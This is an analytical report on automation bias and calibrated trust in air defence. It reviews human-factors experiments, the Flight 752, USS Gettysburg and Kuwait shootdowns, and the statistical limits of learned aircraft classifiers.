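The distrust may not be specific to machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, people screening X-ray images made too little use of advice from both an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Professionals can also gain little from good predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

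The same person can rely on automation both too much and too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. They also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. An air defence operator could likewise stop examining tracks that the software labels friendly, yet still override it whenever a track catches his attention.

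Both errors are even easier to explain in a crew, because its members have different experiences with the machine. An operator who has spent the morning dismissing false tracks may ignore a correct warning, while a colleague who has just come on shift and seen none may accept a wrong one. Their average trust would look reasonable, but neither has *calibrated trust*, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand.

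Military organisations can encourage either error. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) see the Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human. The 2026 West Point paper uses the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Fogarty's investigation does not support that, because a crew member chose the aircraft's label and no software recommended "airliner" for the crew to reject.

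### From volunteers to air defence crews

Horowitz and Kahn justify testing the general public by arguing that ordinary people should identify aircraft about as well as the military staff who would do the job. The cadets' much higher practice scores are evidence against this. Training can improve aircraft identification, and someone who can recognise an aircraft has a better basis for disagreeing with a machine.

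Expertise does not remove automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers observed errors of both omission and commission among airline pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits, and some pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a review of the idea, cites a finding that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. It also cites a mammogram study in which less experienced radiologists tended to follow the AI more. Experience may therefore help people to recognise bad advice but make them less likely to notice problems that the automation fails to flag, though these studies are too different to establish that.

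Most of these experiments tested one person at a time, while an air defence crew is a team. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) describes a command-and-control experiment with 60 "teams", but each consisted of one person and two software agents. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students working alone and found that the pairs made as many errors as the individuals.

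The second student in each pair added almost nothing. Across the experiment, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events on average, or 31 per cent. If each member of a pair had a 31 per cent chance of missing an event, and the two watched independently, both would miss it less than 10 per cent of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. The pairs missed far more than this. Each may have relied on the other, or both may have waited for the computer to announce the event. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, and the two had never trained together. A practised crew with divided responsibilities might do better, although on the Vincennes the officer beside Rogers also relied on colleagues instead of his display.

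The largest difference between the laboratory and air defence is how often the machine fails. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants received wrong advice about half the time. A fielded classifier might be wrong once in a thousand tracks. Researchers rarely test machines that reliable because it is expensive to run enough trials to observe their errors. At that error rate, the 40 students who used Skitka's aid would have encountered only about four errors in their combined 4,000 events.

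People probably catch fewer errors when errors are rare. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Operators may also never have seen their aid fail. A trainee who works through 200 tracks with an aid that errs on one track in a thousand has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it err.

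The case for not overriding an aid is stronger when its errors are rare. Suppose an aid makes one error in 1,000 tracks, and an operator catches it but wrongly overrides one in a hundred of the correct answers. He corrects one error and introduces about ten. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the Navy, which tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does it more safely. But a launch is nearly the same every time, and the pilot's correction offers little benefit. An unidentified aircraft near a war zone may present a situation the developers never saw, and the one error the operator corrects may involve an airliner. The number of overrides therefore matters less than whether operators make them in the right cases.

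### Remedies and the size of their effects

Researchers have measured several simple remedies, usually in a single experiment each.

| Remedy | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias and how to avoid it | Students, alone and in pairs | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six; missed events did not change |
| Telling people that they must verify every instruction | Same students | 3.31 of six, not reliably different from 3.84 |
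| Showing the word "Verify" with each instruction | Same students | No measurable effect |
| Adding a second person | Same students | No measurable effect |
| Making people accountable for their performance | Airline pilots | No significant effect |
| Describing the AI as extensively tested | Adults in nine countries | Changed answers rose by about 1.7 percentage points |
| Describing the aid, human or AI, as extensively tested | West Point cadets | Changed answers rose from 4.6 to 8.5 per cent |

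Teaching people about automation bias had the largest clear benefit. It cut errors of commission by about a third, but the students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. It had no effect on errors of omission, probably because a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check. The students received this teaching immediately before the test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

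Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a commander cannot produce the same benefit by telling operators they will answer for mistakes.

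Kahn and colleagues see good judgement in the cadets' response to the word "tested", because the cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as better tested. But the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, and the cadets could not check it. Trusting such a claim is reasonable if it is honest, but if a manufacturer exaggerates how well it has tested a classifier, the same habit would make a trained crew more likely to follow the classifier's errors. The specific reliability figures that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave their participants were more useful because they were true and changed with the aid's performance.

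Explanations of a machine's output have had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they make people examine the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An operator with ten seconds to decide could easily find almost any explanation too demanding.

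Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy in their fact-checking task was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This avoids asking people to check answers they would hardly examine anyway. This policy would be much riskier in air defence, where a confident error can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Patriot's rule-based software did not indicate any uncertainty to its crew when it misclassified the Tornado, so a policy based on confidence would have left that decision to the software.

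## 2020 to 2026: shootdowns over Tehran, the Red Sea and Kuwait

Two air defence crews lacked the always-accurate gauges available to the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who also knew that the computer could be wrong. Near Tehran in 2020, a launcher's display showed aircraft in the wrong direction. In the Red Sea in 2024, sailors on watch did not know that their equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was malfunctioning. A third shootdown, over Kuwait in 2026, has competing explanations. There is no public evidence of a learned model in any of the three cases, so they apply to machine learning only by analogy.

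### Flight 752 and the launcher that pointed the wrong way

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. It expected the United States to strike back. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, had moved mobile missile launchers around Tehran and put their crews on the highest alert. Airliners kept flying from Imam Khomeini airport. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off at 06:12, and less than three minutes later the crew of one launcher fired at it. All 176 people on board died.

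For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, and several blamed an engine fire or a technical fault. Two official accounts followed. The first, *بررسی سانحه پرواز PS752* ("Investigation of the accident to Flight PS752", 2021), is the final report of Iran's civil Aircraft Accident Investigation Board. The investigators looked for root causes only on the civil side and in the coordination between civil and military authorities, and left the military's errors to the military courts. They reconstructed the launch to check the armed forces' version against other evidence, and drew on a simulation in which the judicial authorities set up air defence systems in similar positions and arranged similar flights.

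The second is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Civil servants with access to classified intelligence wrote it, but they could not inspect the launcher's recorders or question the crew. Both governments had interests at stake. Iran was explaining the conduct of its own forces, and Canada had lost 55 citizens and intended to seek reparations.

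The launcher was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own search radar, tracking radar and short-range missiles. Such a system must be aligned with north to show correctly where an aircraft is coming from. Both governments accept that this one was probably misaligned by about 105 degrees. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, gave 107 degrees from an earlier Iranian report. The figures are compatible because Iran's investigators put the uncertainty of their estimate at 2 degrees either way.

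This is a registration error, like the radar bias of 0.3 degrees discussed earlier but 350 times as large. It rotated the picture around the launcher, so that an aircraft 10 km away would have appeared about 16 km from its true position. Flight 752 was approaching from the airport in the south-east but seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The error did not affect distance, height or speed. The missile specialists the Canadian team consulted said the operator should still have been able to see an aircraft climbing, although they did not know how precisely this model displayed altitude. They also thought he might have concentrated on a sector he had to guard against attack from Iraq, and so given too little weight to signs that the target was an airliner.

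He had some reason to expect a cruise missile. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guard Corps's aerospace force, said the air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit.

### Forty-three seconds and a call that nobody received

The Iranian timeline, which the Government of Canada reproduces, runs as follows:

1. At 06:13:56 the operator detected the airliner and began to classify it as a threat.
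2. At 06:14:19 he tried to report it to his coordination centre. The centre's recordings contain no such message.
3. At 06:14:39, having heard nothing, he fired.
4. At 06:14:56 the missile exploded near the aircraft.
5. At 06:15:09 he fired a second missile.

He therefore had 43 seconds between detection and launch, and waited 20 seconds for an answer. Hajizadeh told the press that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's investigators say some of their times may be off by up to two seconds, which is too little to explain the difference. A ten-second deadline also does not easily explain the second launch, which came half a minute after the first. By Iran's account, the operator had seen that the first missile had not destroyed the target. The specialists told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance.

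WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), a news report on Iran's interim findings, notes that individual units had no authority to fire without an order. The procedure therefore required two people to agree before a launch. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the launcher enforced this rule, and when the operator got no answer, he decided alone to fire.

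According to the final report, the operator's message never reached the command. If that is right, nobody above him knew there was a decision to make. WGBH wrote that the command "never responded", which could suggest that an officer heard the report and ignored it. Under Iran's procedure, silence counted as a refusal, but the operator seems to have thought it left the choice to him. That difference may be easy to miss in training if the radio always works.

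### Where Iran and Canada disagree

The Canadian team found no evidence against the central claim that the operator mistook the airliner for an attacker and fired without permission. It also found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. The disagreements are about how the operator came to be in a position to do this.

| Question | Iran's account | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How did the launcher lose its alignment? | Through human error when it moved 100 metres at 04:54 | Such a short move does not normally call for realignment, so the claim needs more evidence |
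| Was the radar on before 06:07? | No, the launcher was on standby | Probably yes, given the level of alert |
| Why did the call fail? | Communication between launcher and centre was defective | The failure is unverified. Overload is more likely than jamming |
| How great was the risk to flights leaving Tehran? | Low | Much higher, and Iran's analysis was "severely flawed" |
| Who failed? | The operator, through a chain of errors | The operator, his immediate command and more senior authorities |

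The dispute about the radar matters most for assigning responsibility. Nine airliners had left the airport that morning before Flight 752, four of them after the launcher's supposed move. If the radar was on, each of the four probably appeared to come from Iraq. The operator should have reported them to his command, which could have compared his directions with the civil radar picture and noticed the mismatch. The Canadian team therefore concludes that the command very likely missed "numerous opportunities" to find the fault.

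If Iran is right about the standby period, the operator did not have those opportunities. The last of the four flights left at 05:39, almost half an hour before he switched the radar on. Flight 752 would have been the first departing airliner he saw on the misaligned display.

The Canadian version is more plausible in one respect, because a crew on the highest alert would have little reason to leave its radar off for more than an hour. But if it is right, something must have kept the crew from firing at the earlier flights. The team thinks the operator probably asked his command about them and received a reply. If so, his command had repeatedly corrected his mistakes without finding their common cause, and the fault went unnoticed because the working radio kept it harmless. The team inferred these exchanges from Iran's stated procedures. It had no record of them, and Iran released none.

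Other safeguards may have been missing. Flight 752's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment often interrogates on a different radio band from civil transponders. If the launcher had such equipment, no airliner could have answered it. The Canadian team could not find out whether the launcher had any IFF at all. The Tor-M1 can also carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. The vehicle normally has a crew of three or four, yet Iran described the actions of only one man. The team had unconfirmed information that he may have been an instructor on the system, which would make lack of training a less likely explanation.

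Iran relied on a single measure to protect departing airliners, which required the military to approve each flight before it started its engines so that the air defence network would know about it. Flight 752 was approved at 05:55. A joint civil and military centre had its flight details and the civil radar data. Nothing published shows that this information reached the launcher, where someone would have needed it at 06:14.

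The Canadian team argues that Iran should have closed the airspace over Tehran. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentification "very high" on routes across the Iraqi border and "high" on four airways in the west, and controllers stopped using those airways at about 05:15. The military rated departures from Tehran as low risk, although it had placed launchers beside their route. After the shootdown it repeated the assessment, adding the chain of errors that had led to the launch, and again found that the flight had been safe to operate. An assessment that gives the same result after including the errors behind an accident is of little use for preventing another. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have been costly for airlines, but it would have kept airliners out of danger regardless of what the operator believed or whether his radio worked.

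### Two services, two attitudes to automation

The comparison between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis became more prominent in November 2024, when Kahn and colleagues published their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They noted that Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing unless a person stops it. Aegis crews can switch on separate sets of rules that send IFF challenges within a chosen area, assign identities, or delete tracks that look like weather. If one service has more trouble with automation bias, the reason should lie in how it trains and organises its crews.

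On this account, the Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode. In the Navy, several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working.

Kahn and colleagues described neither service's approach as fail-safe. They cited the Vincennes as proof that a preference for human decisions can also end in disaster, and did not conclude that the Navy had the better protection against automation bias. Their evidence consists of manuals, accident reports and earlier research, and they had no measurements of how often crews in either service catch a wrong label.

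Under the 1991 manual, a crew that receives no correct IFF reply should send as many aircraft as possible to investigate, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". So the Navy taught its sailors to doubt the equipment, but also taught them a rule that, when time is short, would have them label a contact hostile because of an equipment failure.

### The night of the Gettysburg

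About a month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention any technical fault. Details of the technical faults come from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation report and a press briefing by senior officers it does not name.

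The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts had been in the Red Sea for a week when they launched their first attack on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, on 21 December 2024. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Shortly before 02:00 the next day, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft was coming in to land on the carrier. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook it for a cruise missile and fired. The two aviators saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers picked them up.

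A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners while the officer behind him considered ejecting. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

An aircraft returning to a carrier flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile does, so the crew needed other information to tell them apart. Most of its sources had problems that night:

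- *Identification friend or foe.* Sailors described replies that were out of date, replies in the newest military mode that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to correlate with tracks from CEC, the Navy's sensor-sharing network. A jet can then answer correctly and still appear on the shared picture without its answer.
- *Link 16.* The cruiser had lost the data link many times in the preceding days and hours. The investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity over that link.
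- *The ship's radar.* The Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, and the crew had to reduce the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the engagements.
- *The airborne radar.* An E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

"Multiple watchstanders" told the investigators that the ship often had IFF problems, but nobody had reported them properly up the chain of command. The sailors on duty at the time of the shootdown did not know the IFF was not working.

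Because of that gap in their knowledge, crews can overestimate how strongly a missing reply indicates a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that a missile never answers. If friendly jets fail to answer 2 per cent of the time, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and the probability of a missile rises to 98 per cent. If a fault makes half of the friendly replies disappear, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and the probability is 67 per cent. With the same screen in front of them and the 90 per cent threshold used earlier, a crew that believes its IFF is healthy would fire, but a crew that knows about the fault would not.

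The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier group, but it had worked with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had returned three days before the shootdown and had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aviators conflicting information, and the cruiser's crew was confused about what it was shooting at. Some people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them. A cease-fire would have been most valuable after the first launch, when a second aircraft was still in danger.

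### The Navy's conclusions and repairs

The investigators held the cruiser's commanding officer responsible. They concluded that his decision to shoot was neither responsible nor prudent, and was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team was unable to help him, and that some earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control. Action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy replaced him a little over a month later. It withheld the names of those it disciplined and the penalties.

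These findings support different conclusions. Hawley had objected that the Army judged the Patriot director of 2003 with hindsight, and the same objection applies here if "available" means anything that someone on the ship could have found out. The investigators answer that the captain was able to understand and reduce both the technical faults and his crew's lack of proficiency before that night. This argument is stronger than blaming him for the last few seconds, because the faults had been recurring for weeks. On this view, the failure was mainly in preparation and reporting.

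One of the officers at the briefing said that the difficulty of getting IFF equipment to work with other systems was "across the board" and not just on cruisers like the Gettysburg. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Navy had found several faults in Aegis software that put their crews at risk. By December 2025 it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting such faults, and had begun 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. The officer said the software work was still in progress, and TWZ's account of the briefing includes no test results showing how much either measure has helped.

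Without the context of that spending, the three findings in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary suggest that the shootdown was a failure of training and teamwork. Both did fail, but a better-trained crew on another ship might have had the same IFF fault. As with Patriot after 2003, weaknesses in the equipment and in the crew's preparation made each other more dangerous.

### What the Gettysburg does to the comparison

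The shootdown weakens any claim that the Navy's approach is a reliable safeguard. The captain decided to fire, and his trained team's work included identifying the aircraft, so people were as firmly in the loop as they had been on the Vincennes. The team did not provide an independent check because they shared the captain's degraded picture and most of his false assumptions about it. A mild version of this problem appeared in Skitka's experiment, where pairs made as many errors as people working alone.

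It is harder to say whether the crew showed automation bias, because the published details do not establish whether software or a sailor first labelled the jet a cruise missile. The error resembles that of the Vincennes if a sailor chose the label, and is closer to the Patriot errors of 2003 if software did. Either way, there is a good case that the crew showed a narrower form of the bias, in which people treat the lack of a signal from a failed device as information. Sailors tend to do this when they do not know the device has failed, and the Navy's warning that IFF can malfunction did not help people who had no sign that it was malfunctioning at the time.

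In the cases described so far, each system's crews shot down two aircraft by mistake. These counts are not enough to rank the two services, because they don't account for how many friendly and civil aircraft each had tracked or how often each had been under attack. The Navy had been shooting down drones and missiles in and around the Red Sea for more than a year before the Gettysburg's mistake, in conditions that Patriot crews did not face in 2003.

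The broader argument of Kahn and colleagues, that organisations shape their operators' errors, holds up better in this case. Seven days together out of 45, faults that nobody passed on and a ship left out of the planning are all organisational failures, and they would have undermined the crew under either service's philosophy. General trust or distrust of automation seems to matter less than whether the people on watch know which parts of their system are working at that moment.

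### Kuwait, March 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. Early commentary blamed automated Patriot batteries. Later press reports, citing unnamed sources, pointed instead to the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. Neither account is an official finding, and the cause should count as unsettled until an investigation identifies the weapon and the person or system that fired it.

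The Patriot fratricides of 2003 made the first explanation easy to believe, but the US Army rules described earlier allow a crew to engage aircraft only in manual mode. An automatic Patriot shot at an F-15E would therefore suggest that the software had classified the fighter as a missile or that the crew was following different rules, since Kuwait's forces need not use American settings. Without evidence of either, the resemblance to 2003 is only a reason to investigate.

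If the later reports are correct, the case has little to do with automated engagement, because a pilot directly controls the weapon by selecting a target and firing at it himself. The relevant questions would be what the pilot's radar and IFF showed him, what his controllers had told him about American flights, and whether he had seen the aircraft or only their tracks.

The number of losses is not evidence for either version. A machine with a faulty classification rule could misidentify three similar fighters in turn, and a pilot who believes that one aircraft in a group is hostile will probably believe the same of the others. Either way, the three losses could come from a single mistake, and a person would have had a chance to stop after the first.

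The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Tighter classification rules and a required human approval would address an automatic Patriot launch, but not a pilot who has already decided to fire. Better exchange of flight plans and identities between allies could help in both cases, so it is the safer choice while the cause remains uncertain.

| | Flight 752, 2020 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 |
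|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Launcher's heading wrong by about 105 degrees; reported failure of communications | IFF replies missing or not correlated with CEC tracks; degraded Link 16; reduced radar coverage | None established |
| Who knew of it | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show; Canada argues that the command should have noticed | Some of the crew knew of repeated IFF faults; those on duty did not know it was not working | Unknown |
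| Last point at which a person could have stopped it | The operator, by waiting for an order or probably by cutting off the missile's guidance | The captain, before firing; for the second jet, anyone able to enforce a cease-fire | The pilot or the battery crew, depending on which account is right |
| Learned model involved | None known | None known | None known |

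## Learned models that identify aircraft and missiles

Developers are building learned models to identify aircraft and missiles, a task that crews got wrong over Tehran and the Red Sea. No such model is known to have been involved in either case. These models, called classifiers, take measurements of a track and return a label with a score.

### From a track to a score

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, describe a classifier for use on a combat aircraft. It works as follows:

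1. The software divides the track into one-second pieces. Each piece holds 50 successive measurements of velocity, acceleration, height, turn rate and radar cross-section, which is a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar.
2. It reduces each series to 11 statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the spread. Two models use these statistics, and a third uses the measurements themselves.
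3. Each model returns a probability for each of eight types of object, including bombers, airliners, helicopters and missiles.
4. The software combines the three answers with one another and then with those from earlier seconds, so the label can improve as the track gets longer.
5. A further model uses the type and the geometry to call the object hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The signs of an attack include getting closer and pointing at the observing aircraft.

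By these signs, the jet that the Gettysburg shot down would also have looked like an attacker.

The probabilities in step 3 usually come from a simple formula. Suppose a model has added up the evidence for three types and reached totals of 3 for "airliner", 1 for "bomber" and 0 for "fighter". The formula raises *e* to each total, then divides each result by the sum of all three. For the airliner this gives *e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so an aircraft of a type not on the list still gets one of the listed labels, possibly with a high probability.

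*Bayesian Target Identification and Classification* (Bodenmüller, 2019) explains how existing military systems combine transponder replies with other clues. For each source, such as IFF or a flight plan, engineers prepare a table with the probability of each possible report from each class of object. The software multiplies the probabilities from all the sources for each class, then multiplies the result by the "Force Mix Ratio", the share of that class that commanders expect in the area. A second table lists how harmful each wrong label would be, and the software proposes the label with the lowest expected harm. This table can change with the alert state, so the same track may get a different label in peacetime than in a crisis.

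Several naval and ground-based air defences already identify aircraft and missiles with a statistical calculation that uses numbers chosen by people. A learned model either estimates those numbers from examples or replaces the whole calculation.

### Tests, announcements and a request for bids

Most of the public record since 2018 is research and announcements. Zhou (2018) wrote in *Using Apache Spark to Speed Analysis of ADS-B Aircraft-Tracking Data Techniques* that the US Navy was "exploring the feasibility" of machine learning for identification. His thesis used position reports that aircraft broadcast, and its main result was faster processing. Another Naval Postgraduate School project tried to recognise commercial flights by their movement.

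The most advanced public test was on an F-35 fighter. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a learned model on the jet had identified the sources of radio signals during a flight in Nevada and shown its identification on the pilot's display. The company called this a first for a tactical AI model. Engineers then labelled new signals, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Lockheed Martin said in the announcement that the model resolved ambiguities, but not how many signals it identified or got wrong. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) reports that a person stays in the loop for now.

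In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose software that combines radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. Military Times reports that the software should issue "confidence-scored alerts" for use with a person in the loop, with a person on the loop, or in automated processes. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Bidders should also show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems. The request doesn't show how well such software works, and neither do the partnerships on AI for missile defence that Northrop Grumman formed with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI.

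There is little public evidence that any force relies on a learned model to label the tracks in a ship's or battery's air picture. Such models may be in secret use, in which case their error rates are also secret.

### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose a network holds 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 99 per cent of the others. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks as hostile, along with 9.9 of the 990 others. About 20 tracks are therefore labelled hostile, and half of them are friendly or neutral.

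The share of false alarms depends heavily on how many of the tracks are hostile:

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Other tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 91% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% | 1 |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% | 5 |

The model performs equally well in every row, but a crew that learned to trust it during a heavy raid would be badly wrong to trust it as much on a quiet day. When 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, the model can mislabel no more than about one in 900 of the other tracks if nine in ten of its flags are to be correct. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a program that never flagged anything would also be right 99 per cent of the time.

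A high confidence score does not solve this. Developers often train a model on similar numbers of each class so that it has enough examples of the rare ones. Bhutia and colleagues used 500 tracks of each type. If half of the training tracks were hostile, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a track is hostile if half the tracks in the sky are also hostile. Where only one in 100 is hostile, those odds must be divided by 99, which leaves 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. A score of 0.90 would then mean a chance of about 8 per cent.

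The correction is easy if someone knows the real mix, but in 2003 the expected mix was wrong. Brookings notes that Patriot units went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, but allied aircraft soon filled the sky. Patriot used fixed rules rather than a learned model, but a model trained for the expected war would have overstated the danger of almost every track it flagged. The process that Bodenmüller describes allows operators to enter the mix themselves, but a crew that wrongly expects an attack would then raise the hostile score of every track on the screen.

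### Few real attacks and many simulated ones

Models can learn from almost unlimited examples of civil flights but few examples of attacks. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, lists the scarcity of combat data among the main limits of military decision aids. Semafor cites a warning that countries hide what their aircraft can do.

Even a manufacturer with years of recordings may have few it can use. In *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets*, Tennebø (2022) studied Saab's artillery-locating radars, which track shells and rockets in flight. Saab employed him and supplied more than 200,000 tracks. Many had no reliable record of what had been fired, and others were duplicates or showed birds and helicopters. He could use only 2,259, including 37 of shells from light guns and 16 of heavy rockets.

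This shortage affects rare classes most. One neural network reached 87 per cent accuracy overall but recognised only 3 per cent of the light-gun shells. It had not finished training, but longer training raised that figure to only 40 per cent. All the heavy rockets came from a single series of firings. Tennebø divided the tracks at random, so the models were trained on some rockets from that series and tested on the others. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would recognise a heavy rocket fired somewhere else.

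Developers can simulate as many attacks as they want, but a model trained on simulated tracks also learns the simulation's errors. Bhutia and colleagues simulated airliners flying at 75 to 105 metres per second, while a real airliner cruises at about 250. Within their training limits, only fighters and air-to-air missiles could fly at 250 metres per second at cruising height. A model trained on these tracks could therefore mistake a real airliner for a military aircraft or a missile. Their model's 88 per cent accuracy could not reveal this problem because they tested it on tracks from the same simulation and not on real flights.

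Simulated behaviour can also be too easy to tell apart. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a system that guesses what a drone intends to do. Eight simple statistics were enough to separate its simulated behaviours with up to 100 per cent accuracy over whole flights, and with about 90 per cent accuracy in the 30-second windows the system uses. When such a basic method does so well, a high score for a sophisticated model is little evidence of its ability. The developers call the gap between simulation and reality their main limitation and plan to collect at least 500 real flights for each kind of behaviour.

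### When conditions change

Distribution shift can reduce accuracy even if the training data were good. A model may have learned that aircraft from one direction are airliners because the nearest airport lies there. After the battery moves, relying on that direction leads to errors. When the layout of the protected site changed in the tests of *DroneShield-AI*, accuracy fell to 69 per cent with the original inputs but was 90 per cent with inputs that did not depend on the site's scale. Tennebø took a similar precaution by leaving out each projectile's distance and bearing.

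Careful choice of inputs protects only against changes that developers anticipated, and larger models do not remove the problem. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which covers images rather than radar tracks, cites tests in which even models built for such imagery coped unevenly with different kinds of change in the data. It studies software that detects such changes after deployment, and treats the delay before detection as an important measure. In air defence, a monitor that needs 200 unusual tracks to detect a change would give no warning during the first 199.

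Retraining between flights, as on the F-35, could shorten how long a model stays out of date, but it leaves little time to check whether learning a new signal has made the model worse at recognising an old one.

### Scores that are too high

Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a higher score. Once the model gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can still make it more confident, and this confidence carries over to new cases, where it is less accurate. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern image classifiers were overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities corrected much of the problem. Developers choose that number using recorded examples, so the correction may fail when conditions change.

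Bhutia and colleagues use a cruder safeguard. If a model was wrong on 19 per cent of the test samples, the software assigns 19 per cent of its belief to "don't know". No single answer can then receive all the belief, but the "don't know" share does not grow when an unfamiliar aircraft appears.

Combining answers over time can restore the false certainty. Suppose a model compares only "bomber" and "airliner", gives "bomber" a probability of 60 per cent every second for 20 seconds, and the software treats the answers as independent. The odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to about 3,300 to 1, or 99.97 per cent. But the aircraft resembles a bomber in the twentieth second for the same reason as in the first, so the later answers add little information. Bhutia and colleagues reduce this risk by moving conflicting belief to a joint answer, "bomber or airliner". When scoring whole tracks, they count that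 answer as correct for either type. This is sensible for a warning display, but the reported accuracy then overstates how well the system can tell a bomber from an airliner.

### Missing replies and wrong labels

A model needs a value for every input, so the software must fill in any missing ones. If it enters zero for an unknown height, an airliner may look like a missile skimming the sea. Even a separate marker for "missing" can mislead the model. If every friendly jet in the training data answered IFF, the model will treat silence as strong evidence of an enemy, and a broken transponder or a fault like the one on the Gettysburg will then cause it to identify a friendly jet as an enemy with high confidence.

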